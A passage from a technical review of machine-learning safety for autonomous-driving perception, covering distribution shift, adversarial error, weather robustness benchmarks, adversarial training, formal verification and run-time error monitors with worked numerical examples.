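In the pneumonia example, by contrast, a hospital trains a model on chest X-rays taken in summer, when few patients have the disease, and uses it in winter, when many do. The disease looks the same on the X-rays in both seasons. Long-tailed data are a special case of this change in class frequencies, in which a few classes supply most of the training examples but the test set contains every class equally often.

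Label distribution shift can also change the best answer for an ambiguous picture. Suppose a vague upright shape appears in 10% of pictures with a pedestrian and 1% of pictures without one. If half of all pictures contain a pedestrian, a picture with the shape has a 91% chance of containing one. If only 5% do, the chance falls to 34%. A detector fitted to busy streets will therefore raise too many alarms on an empty country road, even though people look the same in both places.

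### The same misses under different reference distributions

An invented pedestrian detector shows how the definitions work with numbers. It errs on 2% of day frames and 12% of night frames. Its developers trained and tested it by day only, so they report an error of 2%. On the road, 30% of the frames come from night driving, and the error in use is

$$0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 12\% = 1.4\% + 3.6\% = 5\%$$

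The generalization error is 2%. The remaining 3 percentage points are distributional error, which comes from covariate shift, because darkness changes the images but not the meaning of "pedestrian".

Now suppose the developers collect new training and test sets in which 30% of the frames come from night driving. Retraining on them would probably reduce the night error. But to show how the classification changes even if the detector's behavior does not, assume the new detector makes exactly the same mistakes as the old one, perhaps because the camera gathers too little light. The error on the test set is now 5%, the same as the error in use. The distributional error is now zero, and the same missed pedestrians count as generalization error.

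| Frames used for training and testing | Generalization error | Error in use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 30% at night | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| 50% at night | 7% | 5% | −2 points |

The detector in the last row does better on the road than in testing because the test set had a larger share of hard frames. It has no distributional error, which Mohseni and colleagues define as an increase in error from testing to the road, but it misses as many people as the other two detectors.

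The type of an error therefore depends on the reference distribution as well as on the event. An investigator with video of a crash still needs to know what data the developers collected to tell a generalization error from a distributional one. A company could remove distributional errors from its records by describing its training data more broadly, without preventing any misses.

No one can sort the individual misses in the example by type either. The first detector gets 50 of 1,000 frames on the road wrong, 14 by day and 36 at night. Of those 50 errors, 30 are distributional, because the detector would have got only 20 frames wrong if night had been as easy as day. But 6 of the 36 night errors belong to the ordinary 2%, and no test can identify which 6. Avižienis and colleagues use "error" to mean one wrong state at one moment, but distributional error is a difference between two averages.

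### Adversarial error

Mohseni and colleagues define adversarial error as a misprediction due to synthetic perturbations added to a clean input. The attacker intends to cause the error but leaves the input's meaning unchanged, so a person would still label it correctly. The best-known attacks on images change every pixel slightly. Others shift parts of the image, alter the shape of a 3D surface, or use a printed patch on a real object. Attacks on text replace words with synonyms.

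The usual mathematical form looks for the worst permitted change $\delta$ to a picture $x$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, $f$ is the model, and the condition under the maximum means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates this worst case with little computation. It calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction.

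Adversarial error cannot be added to the other two types. The 2% and the 3 points in the day-and-night example are averages over frames that occur with some natural frequency. An error rate under attack depends on how large a change the tester permits and how cleverly the tester searches, and it does not measure how often attacks will happen. Measured adversarial error also tends to be too low. Many attacks use the model's gradients, which show how the loss changes with each pixel, and some defences merely make the gradients hard to calculate. A model with such a defence resists the standard attacks but fails against one designed for it, so Mohseni and colleagues recommend testing with several strong and varied attacks.

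### Gaps and overlaps between the categories

The three roots omit concept shift, in which $p(y\mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same. The same pictures arrive as often as before, but their correct labels are different. The resulting mistakes are distributional errors by definition, because the joint distribution changes. A driving system that predicts whether a person at the kerb will step out might encounter concept shift in a new city, where people with the same posture at the same kind of crossing usually wait. A manufacturer can also cause it by changing the labels, for example by deciding to count people on electric scooters as pedestrians. Mohseni and colleagues call their three roots the most common ones and do not claim that the list is complete. But concept shift belongs in a safety checklist, because a monitor that checks only incoming pictures would not detect it.

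Out-of-distribution samples don't fit well with the other two roots because they are single inputs, while covariate shift and label distribution shift are properties of whole distributions. Their appearance also meets the formula for covariate shift, since a kind of picture that had zero probability in training now has a positive probability. Their distinguishing feature is new content, which Mohseni and colleagues describe as lying beyond reasonably foreseeable shifts, but people can disagree about what was foreseeable.

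Whether an input is out-of-distribution also depends on which labels the model can choose from. A horse on the road is out-of-distribution for a model that must classify everything as a car, bus, truck or person, because none of those labels is correct. For a detector that only answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", the same horse has a correct label, "no pedestrian".

Intent is an even less stable criterion. Mohseni and colleagues list *ImageNet-A*, a collection of unaltered photographs that fool image classifiers, under covariate shift, although its nickname is "natural adversarial examples". Their adversarial benchmarks include worst-case fog, which a program adds to a picture to cause a mistake. The same fog would be a covariate shift if it occurred naturally but an adversarial error if an attacker produced it.

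Other researchers use the word "adversarial" without requiring intent. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car approaches a stop sign. In one run, a tree partly hides the sign in extreme weather, and the study calls the tree an "adversarial object". In another run, the weather is clear and the sign has adversarial alterations. Under the 2022 definitions, only the altered sign could produce an adversarial error.

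The adversarial error category also fits poorly with the survey's distinction between safety and security. Mohseni and colleagues state that an attacker who exploits a weakness is a security threat, not a design limitation. Yet they count adversarial error among the limits of a model's dependability and include defences against it regardless of the attacker's role. This is defensible for a developer, who has to correct the same network whether or not there was an attack, but an accident investigator would have to establish who made the mark on the sign, and why, before choosing a category.

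### Driving perception in bad weather

Real changes in driving conditions rarely match only one root. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. They then tested them, without further training, on 3,134 pictures of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC.

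Their main measure, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and the area its box shares with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table gives the percentage drop in the score from clear weather, as a range over the five detectors.

| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Labelled objects at night |
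|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four classes | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% | 2,908 |
| Cars | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% | 2,000 |
| People | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% | 829 |
| Buses | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% | 57 |
| Trucks | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% | 22 |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. However, the average overstates the loss for the most common objects because it weights the four classes equally, even though the night pictures contain only 22 trucks. The figures for people are more reliable. YOLO11m, which scored best in clear weather, made more errors on people at night, mostly by missing them. It found 55% of the labelled people by day and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" detections that were correct fell only from 75% to 74%.

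Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. For the three YOLO models, the average mismatch stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. But this calculation covers only the boxes a detector produced, not the people it missed, so a detector can miss more people while its confidence scores remain well matched to its accuracy.

The clear pictures and the bad-weather pictures come from different collections, although Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the environment. The clear test pictures contain on average about 11 cars and 1.2 people, and the night pictures about 4 cars and 1.7 people. Label distribution shift therefore accompanied the covariate shift, and the streets, cameras and labelling habits may have differed too.

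The fog results suggest the same problem. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682). Fog is unlikely to help a camera, so the foggy pictures were probably easier in some other way. If the night pictures were easier too, darkness alone would lower the score by more than the table shows. The formula also sets every improvement to zero, so the percentages don't show any gains.

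Researchers can avoid this confusion by degrading existing recordings, so that the streets and labels stay the same. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds controlled, repeatable degradations to the camera, radar and lidar recordings in a widely used driving dataset (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). Simulated damage may differ from real dirt or a real sensor failure, but it lets researchers change one sensor at a time.

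Testing each sensor separately matters because the same change in weather shifts each one's data differently. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that bad weather and darkness reduce contrast and add noise in camera images, while scattering makes lidar data sparse and unstable. Radar is less affected but gives only coarse geometry.

### Whether robustness to one error carries over to another

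Mohseni and colleagues warn that training a model for one kind of shift can make it worse on another, citing *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020). Developers therefore may not be able to tackle the error types one by one or fix them all with a single remedy.

Li and colleagues compared ways of training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on tests that happen to cover all three types of error. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are used to test generalization. *ImageNet-A* contains photographs that fool classifiers, *ImageNet-C* adds 75 artificial corruptions, and Stylized-ImageNet keeps an object's shape but removes its texture. FGSM is the adversarial attack. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the *ImageNet-C* column, where they are error scores and lower is better.

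| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet | FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | 2.0 | 75.0 | 7.4 | 17.1 |
| On Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 2.4 | 77.3 | 56.2 | 5.6 |
| Blended pairs of pictures (CutMix and MoEx) | 79.0 | 8.0 | 74.8 | 5.0 | 41.0 |
| Distorted pictures (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8 | 3.9 | 53.6 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 76.9 | 3.5 | 67.5 | 17.4 | 27.4 |

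Training on stylised pictures greatly improved the network's score on that benchmark, but it lost 16 points on ordinary photographs and became much easier to attack. Blending pairs of pictures more than doubled accuracy under attack but slightly reduced accuracy on stylised pictures. These results support the warning.

The first of them must be interpreted carefully, though, for the same reason as in the day-and-night example. For a network trained on stylised pictures, those pictures are the source distribution, so ordinary photographs are the shifted data. Part of its loss on photographs is distributional error caused by the new training set.

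The method in the last row avoided such trade-offs. Li and colleagues trained their network on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon, and gave it partial credit for both labels. The network outperformed standard training in all five tests, although it did not have the best score on any of the three shifted benchmarks.

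The frequencies that make up an image explain some of the trade-offs. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the scene, and high frequencies are fine details that vary from pixel to pixel. Random noise is strong in the high frequencies, whereas fog and loss of contrast mainly affect the low ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that training networks on either noisy pictures or attacked pictures helped against noise and many types of blur, but made the networks worse in fog and at low contrast. The study suggests that both kinds of training make a network rely more on low frequencies, which fog corrupts.

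This finding doesn't match the survey's categories. The survey classes noise and fog together as covariate shifts and puts attacks in a separate category, yet training against attacks helped with noise and hurt with fog. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a stronger view, that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of a model's limited robustness to random noise. If that is right, attackers only find weaknesses that noise would eventually expose, and deliberately caused errors don't involve a separate mechanism in the network.

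Robustness carries over between similar corruptions, but less so between different families. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) cites evidence that further training on blur from a shaking camera helps with blur from poor focus, and the reverse, and that robustness to one kind of noise is closely related to robustness to others. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), however, networks trained on some artificial corruptions were mostly robust only to those corruptions, and robustness to artificial corruptions did not extend to real changes in the data. A detector that passes a test with computer-generated rain may therefore still fail in a real storm.

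The strength of a shift matters as well as its kind. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that the models most robust to a mild shift were not always the most robust to a slightly stronger one. Whether models trained on a strong shift also handled milder ones depended on the task. A digit classifier trained on clean and very noisy pictures handled the levels of noise in between, but one trained on upright and strongly rotated digits failed on some of the smaller rotations. Testing a car in light rain and in a downpour may therefore reveal little about how it performs in moderate rain.

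Some theoretical work tries to put a limit on such failures. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses a method called robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable level of loss $\tau$. It requires that any loss above $\tau$ grow at most in proportion to the distance between the actual distribution $P$ and a nominal one $P_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] - \tau \le k_\tau \, d(P, P_0)$$

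The constant $k_\tau$ measures fragility, and a smaller value means that the model degrades more slowly as conditions change. The guarantee is informative only to the extent that the distance $d$ reflects how difficult a change is for the network. Adversarial attacks show that a mathematically small change to the pixels can be difficult.

The ranking of methods also depends on how much of the shift is new. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compared prediction methods on gene data in which some shifts had already occurred during training. Two methods designed to protect against the shifts seen in training did best when the test data contained only those shifts. When the test data contained unseen kinds of shift, the errors of these two methods rose sharply with the strength of the shift, while the errors of a method designed for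 the worst case stayed relatively stable.

The main evidence that robustness is general comes from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). Jeon, Choi and colleagues evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data and examined more than 100,000 models. They created three kinds of shift by controlling attributes such as colour. In the first, an attribute was correlated with the label in training but not in testing. For example, every square in the training data might be red. In the second, some values of an attribute were rare in training, and in the third, some were missing from training altogether. All three would generally count as covariate shift, because changing a square's colour doesn't change its label.

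Methods that improved results on one of these shifts tended to improve them on the others, even when designed for only one. Combinations of shifts were usually harder than single ones. The misleading link between attribute and label was the hardest single shift, and adding another shift to it made almost no difference. A taxonomy that groups all three together therefore hides a difference in difficulty that developers would want to know about.

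Jeon and colleagues also report that simple data augmentation, such as random changes to the training images, did best overall, but its effect depended on the networks' starting weights. With augmentation, networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on average from 61.6% to 68.3% across three real-world datasets, while networks trained from scratch fell from 53.9% to 51.2%.

These results don't contradict the findings on fog and noise, because Jeon and colleagues averaged over eight datasets, and a method can help on average while harming performance in one condition. The datasets contain simple shapes, toys, faces, clothes, wildlife, satellite images and tissue samples, but none consists of driving scenes. The average matters less to a carmaker than the condition in which performance gets worse, so a detector trained to resist noise or attacks still needs a separate test in fog.

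## The 2022 survey's three safety strategies

Mohseni and colleagues' second classification, the main table of their survey, sorts techniques by remedy, because knowing where an error came from is not enough to decide what to do about it. It has three strategies, each with three groups of techniques.

| Strategy | Groups, with their techniques | Papers named |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Transparency: visualisation tools, explanations of whole models, explanations of single predictions<br>Specification: of the model, of its environment<br>Verification and testing: formal verification, semi-formal verification, formal testing, end-to-end simulation | 50 |
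| Enhancing performance and robustness | Network architecture: capacity, structure<br>Training: regularization, pretraining, adversarial training, domain generalization<br>Data: active learning, extra weight for hard examples, label correction, augmentation | 60 |
| Run-time error detection | Uncertainty: calibration, estimation<br>Out-of-distribution detection: by distance, by classification, by density<br>Attacks: detection, removal of the attack's effect | 53 |

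### How the papers were chosen and what the table omits

The survey covers 300 papers, and the table lists a little over half of them as representative. Mohseni and colleagues started from key papers on AI safety and from software safety standards, and looked for concerns that the two had in common. They then followed the literature backward and forward through leading conferences, journals and Google Scholar. They wanted reasonable coverage and a balanced number of papers for each concern, so the similar totals in the last column reflect how they selected papers, not which strategy is most researched or works best. They report no search terms or rules for excluding papers, and do not mention whether a second person checked the sorting.

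Mohseni and colleagues cover the design of the learning algorithm, but not the hardware that runs it or the safety of the whole system. Their table therefore omits measures such as a backup radar or a lower speed limit, although either could prevent a collision. The boundary is not strict, since they include end-to-end simulation, which tests a complete vehicle.

The table has no row for procedural safeguards, the last of Varshney's four strategies. Mohseni and colleagues do mention them in the text, where they recommend designing human-machine interaction so that users understand the product and do not misuse it. But a carmaker that used the table as a checklist, as they suggest, could fill every row without asking whether drivers know when to take over.

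### Formal verification

Mohseni and colleagues define an inherently safe model as one that is, or can be proved to be, free of errors in its intended domain. Almost half of the papers they list under this strategy do not meet the definition, because they describe tools for visualising or explaining a network. An explanation may help an engineer find a fault, but it does not prove anything about the network's future outputs.

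Formal verification comes closest to the definition. It needs a system, an environment and a property. For a pedestrian detector, the system is the trained network. The environment might be every version of one pedestrian photograph brightened or darkened by up to 10%. The property is that the network's answer remains "pedestrian". A program then searches the environment for a picture that violates the property. If it finds one, engineers can examine this counterexample and perhaps add it to the training data. If it can show that none exists, they have a proof that also covers the pictures nobody tested.

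Large networks have too many possibilities to check one by one. A common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative (off) and otherwise passes the input on unchanged (on). Once the program fixes which units are off and which are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 20 units can be on or off in about a million combinations, and 300 units in about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can skip many combinations, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

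Faster methods are less precise because they track only the range of values each unit can take. Suppose two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the network's score is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The score is always 0.5, but a method that uses only the two ranges can show only that it lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot prove that the score is positive. Mohseni and colleagues cite a method that combines such ranges with linear bounds and handles networks of up to 10,000 nodes. Its developers used it to verify resistance to changes in brightness and contrast on small image datasets.

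Even with a fast enough solver, we would still have to decide what to prove. The proof described above covers only one photograph and its variants, not photographs of other pedestrians. Proving that the detector finds every pedestrian would require a specification of a pedestrian in pixels, which we lack. Mohseni and colleagues suggest instead specifying how the whole system should behave, such as keeping a minimum distance, and searching in simulation for wrong detections that would make it violate that specification. This search can find dangerous cases but cannot prove that none remain, and its results may not hold on real roads.

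The position had changed little by 2025. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) says that verifying a network's internals gives strong guarantees, but that the method struggles with production-sized models and is limited in the properties it can express. Transparency, a technique for inherently safe design, could meanwhile also be used for run-time monitoring. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes examining the network's internal values for each camera image and discarding the prediction if they lack the features that the network's last stage is known to rely on.

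### Adversarial training

Mohseni and colleagues think that enhancing performance and robustness is perhaps the most common strategy in practice. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for attacks by attacking it during training, shows how it works:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[(1-\lambda)\, L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

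Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f$. The first loss is for the original picture, and the second is the worst-case loss from the formula for adversarial error, with $\epsilon$ again limiting the change to each pixel. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the altered pictures count. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and searches for the alteration of each picture that raises the loss most. A common method, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps and after each one pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$.
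3. It keeps the alterations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the weighted sum of the two losses.
4. It moves on to the next batch and searches again, because the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones for the new weights.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades performance on ordinary pictures against performance on attacked ones. If one detector has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 2.0 on attacked ones, and another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6, then ordinary training ($\lambda = 0$) favours the first. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weighted sums are 1.05 and 0.45, so training would favour the second, although it does worse on ordinary pictures. The sums are equal at $\lambda = 0.125$. The right value for a car depends on how often anyone will attack it and with what result, so the mathematics alone can't determine it.

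The search takes a lot of computation because, with ten steps per picture, the program must run backwards through the network about eleven times for each update instead of once. Mohseni and colleagues cite several shortcuts, including a finding that a single step from a well-chosen random starting point can be as effective as many steps.

The search may also miss the worst alteration, leaving the true maximum loss higher than the one the program trained on. Certified adversarial training addresses this by using techniques from formal verification to calculate an upper bound on the loss that any permitted alteration could cause. It then adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Some versions make training hundreds of times longer, and a faster one that tracks ranges of values is unstable.

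Both forms protect only against the alterations that $\epsilon$ allows. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, and fog changes all of them, so neither stays within the limit. As the comparison of noise and fog showed, training against attacks can make a network worse in fog. Researchers also disagree about how network size affects robustness. Mohseni and colleagues cite findings that larger networks resist attacks better and another that wider networks can be less robust.

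Yang and Wang accept that adversarial training and data augmentation improve robustness statistically, but they object that the benefit depends on the model and the dataset, and that neither method firmly guarantees a requirement will be met. In 2025 experiments by Jeon and colleagues, augmentation helped pretrained networks and harmed those trained from scratch, which supports the first objection.

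### Selective prediction

Run-time error detection deals with the wrong predictions that remain after training. Its main method is selective prediction, also called the reject option. A monitor scores how trustworthy each prediction is and passes it to the planning software only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the system discards the prediction and starts a fail-safe plan.

Suppose that a detector makes errors on 50 of 1,000 frames. A monitor flags 100 frames, and 35 of those contain errors.

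| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 885 | 65 | 950 |
| Detector wrong | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The error rate on accepted frames is 15 in 900, or 1.7%, down from 5% without the monitor. Flagging 100 frames at random would catch about five errors and leave the rate at 5%, so the monitor clearly measures something relevant to error. But 65 of the flagged frames are false alarms. At ten frames per second the example lasts 100 seconds, and no passenger would tolerate a car that braked for all 100 flagged frames in that time. A lower threshold for acceptance would cause fewer false alarms but let more errors through.

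The counts don't show whether the errors occur in a row. In a case study described below, the software continues to track a car ahead through nine consecutive missed detections, but five more lead to a crash. The tracker would compensate for all 15 remaining errors if they were scattered, but the car would still crash if they were consecutive, even though the monitor had lowered the error rate by two thirds.

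The simplest score is the network's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Networks are often overconfident, so researchers try to calibrate them until answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores are 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian", the confidence is

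$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{0}} \approx 98\%, \qquad \text{or with } T=2: \quad \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} \approx 88\%$$

The answer does not change, and when there are only two possible answers, the order of the frames from most to least confident does not change either. A monitor that flags the 100 least confident frames would therefore flag the same frames as before. Better calibration makes the stated confidence match actual accuracy more closely, but it does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the advanced scores it tested beat the network's plain confidence on all datasets, and that methods known to improve calibration or out-of-distribution detection did not reliably find more errors on familiar kinds of image.

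A recent test on driving images gave disappointing results too. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that uses no information from inside the network. It learns readable rules about when an object detector is likely to miss something, based on the weather, type of street, time of day and measures of image quality such as blur and contrast. They trained it on 6,127 images from BDD100K and tested it on the 87% of 2,626 held-out images that were taken in conditions they had already judged suitable for the detector.

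They then compared it with four alternatives on three measures. By their formulas, safety gain is the share of all frames on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct result. The monitor in the invented example would score 3.5%, 1.5% and 6.5%, respectively.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
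|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

Random flagging had the highest safety gain and the lowest residual hazard, but also the highest cost. The new monitor rarely interfered, but it caught only about 4% of the frames with errors. In a second test, which counted only failures to detect a stopped car ahead, it caught none. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that it increases safety more than existing monitors do. They argue that there was little room to improve safety because the detector was already working in suitable conditions. That is plausible for the stopped-car test, where these failures occurred in about 0.5% of frames, but not for the results in the table, where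 the detector missed something in at least 39% of frames.

The table's figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's own error rate, which is the same whichever monitor is in use, but the sums range from 40% to 47%. The rows may therefore come from different samples, and small differences between monitors mean little. The monitor's results are easy to read, though, because it sorted the conditions into ten groups and an engineer can see which two it classes as unreliable.

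### Three error types against three strategies

Mohseni and colleagues present their error types and their strategies separately. Combining the two gives nine cells.

| | Inherently safe design | Performance and robustness | Run-time error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization error | Empty of proofs. Explanations and tests can find mistakes | Full: regularization, larger networks, corrected labels, active learning | Full: calibration, uncertainty estimation |
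| Distributional error | Sparse: proofs for brightness and contrast on small networks, plus simulation | Full: domain generalization, augmentation, pretraining | Full for new kinds of object, partly full for weather and light, empty for changed class frequencies |
| Adversarial error | Partly full: proofs for small networks and small alterations | Full: adversarial training | Full, but stronger attacks have defeated many of the methods |

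The top left cell is empty because a proof needs a precisely stated property, and nobody has written one for "gives the right answer on ordinary pictures". Attacks are easier to handle formally because "a tiny change to the pixels must not change the answer" is a precise statement that an engineer can check without defining a pedestrian. The strategy with the strongest guarantees therefore offers the most protection against deliberate attacks and the least against a detector's everyday mistakes.

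The gap at the right of the middle row concerns label distribution shift, for which Mohseni and colleagues list test data but no group of techniques. A monitor that examines one frame at a time could hardly detect this shift, because a picture of an empty road looks the same whether pedestrians are common or rare in the area. Detecting it would require counting detections over many frames and comparing the total with the training data.

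Several techniques belong in more than one cell. Certified adversarial training uses a proof method to make a network more robust. Uncertainty estimates can trigger an alarm on the road, and they also help developers choose the most informative images for people to label, which is called active learning. Simulated tests reveal hard cases that can be added to the training set. Pretraining improves both robustness and uncertainty estimates. For readability, the table gives each technique one main place, but a team that has covered two cells may be relying on the same technique for both.

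### Wrong outputs or unusual inputs

The survey devotes three of its seven run-time rows to detecting inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. A monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, and an unusual input is only an indirect sign of one. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is right:

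$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. The ideal monitor rejects every input outside this set and accepts the rest. They call the task out-of-model-scope detection. It depends on the particular network, whereas membership of the training distribution depends only on the data.

Detecting unusual images differs from detecting a network's errors. A monitor that checks only for unusual images can reject one that the network gets right, which makes the system less available for no benefit. It can also miss errors the network makes on ordinary images.

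"Unusual" is also hard to define. As Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures from a standard collection, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but there is no clear point at which the pictures stop belonging to the training distribution. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a prediction is right for a labelled test picture.

To measure how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues took three collections of small pictures and paired each with nine sets of unusual inputs. Three of the nine sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 tests. They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unusual picture and accepts every familiar one. For new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least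 half of the tests. It did worse on altered pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The 7% depends on the share of test pictures that show new objects. For example, a test might have 10,000 familiar pictures, of which the network gets 600 wrong, and 10,000 pictures of new objects, all of which it must get wrong. The perfect detector flags only the new objects, so it misses 600 of the 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 100 pictures of new objects, it would miss 600 of 700, or 86%. Truly new objects are rare on most roads, so the 7% probably understates the share of errors the detector would miss there.

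Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on what they were meant to detect. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the out-of-distribution results. This monitor draws a box around the internal values that a network produces for its training pictures and flags any input whose values fall outside. The boxes usually cover all the training pictures, even those the network misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these stretched the boxes considerably. Leaving out misclassified pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms.

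Other papers reach similar conclusions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) notes that four separate fields, including out-of-distribution detection and selective classification, all aim to filter out wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts Guérin and colleagues' target and judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, whatever their cause. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly test the detection of misclassifications and outliers separately, and calls for tests that mix familiar and unusual inputs.

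Defenders of out-of-distribution detection can reasonably reply that nobody knows the true answer on the road, so a monitor can never check directly whether a prediction lies outside the model's scope. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as how unfamiliar the input is. A monitor chosen for its success on the errors in a test set may also fail in situations that the test set lacks. Guérin and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend adding unusual inputs to the tests. They object mainly to how researchers judge monitors, and most existing methods would still be usable if that changed.

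A later paper with Guérin among its authors gives each approach its own job. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combine three monitors for a network that locates the runway during a landing:

- The operational design domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. Engineers can write it as rules and certify it.
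- The out-of-distribution monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the camera image, and rejects extreme values by the standard of the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor reads values from near the end of the network and checks whether they fall within boxes drawn around those of correct detections.

The rules and the image check are applied before the network runs, and the check on its internal values is applied afterwards. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in an existing dataset fell within the landing limits, and the rest were removed before training. An image can therefore resemble a network's training data and still come from conditions in which nobody intends to use the network.

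Dario and colleagues also want to reserve the name "out-of-distribution" for monitors that look only at the input. If an alarm depends on the network's internal values, an engineer cannot tell whether the picture was strange or the network misread a normal one. Under this rule, many of the methods that Mohseni and colleagues list as out-of-distribution detection would belong in a different category. Dario and colleagues also place adversarial attacks among errors on familiar data, whereas the survey treats them as a separate type.

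The new term already has a second meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, an input is out of scope if the internal values lack the features the network needs, whether or not its answer is right. Software can test this condition in flight, unlike the one in Guérin and colleagues' definition. But a network can have the right features and still give a wrong answer, so the two definitions will not always agree.

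### When monitor and model fail together

Mohseni and colleagues advise developers to combine diverse strategies. They reason that no single technique removes all errors, that some techniques help others, and that different ones apply at different stages of a product's life.

The benefit of combining techniques depends on whether they fail on different inputs. In the example of 1,000 frames, the monitor left 15 errors. Suppose the developers add a second monitor that also catches 70% of errors. If its misses are independent of the first monitor's, it will catch about ten of the remaining 15. If it misses the same frames, all 15 remain, and it may still add 65 false alarms. A list of techniques cannot show which will happen, so developers would have to record and compare the errors each monitor misses.

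Shared misses are likely when a monitor learned from the same data as the network, or when it depends on the network's output. Yang and Wang, for example, used the CARLA driving simulator to test a monitor whose rule was written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a tracked pedestrian for 12 frames.

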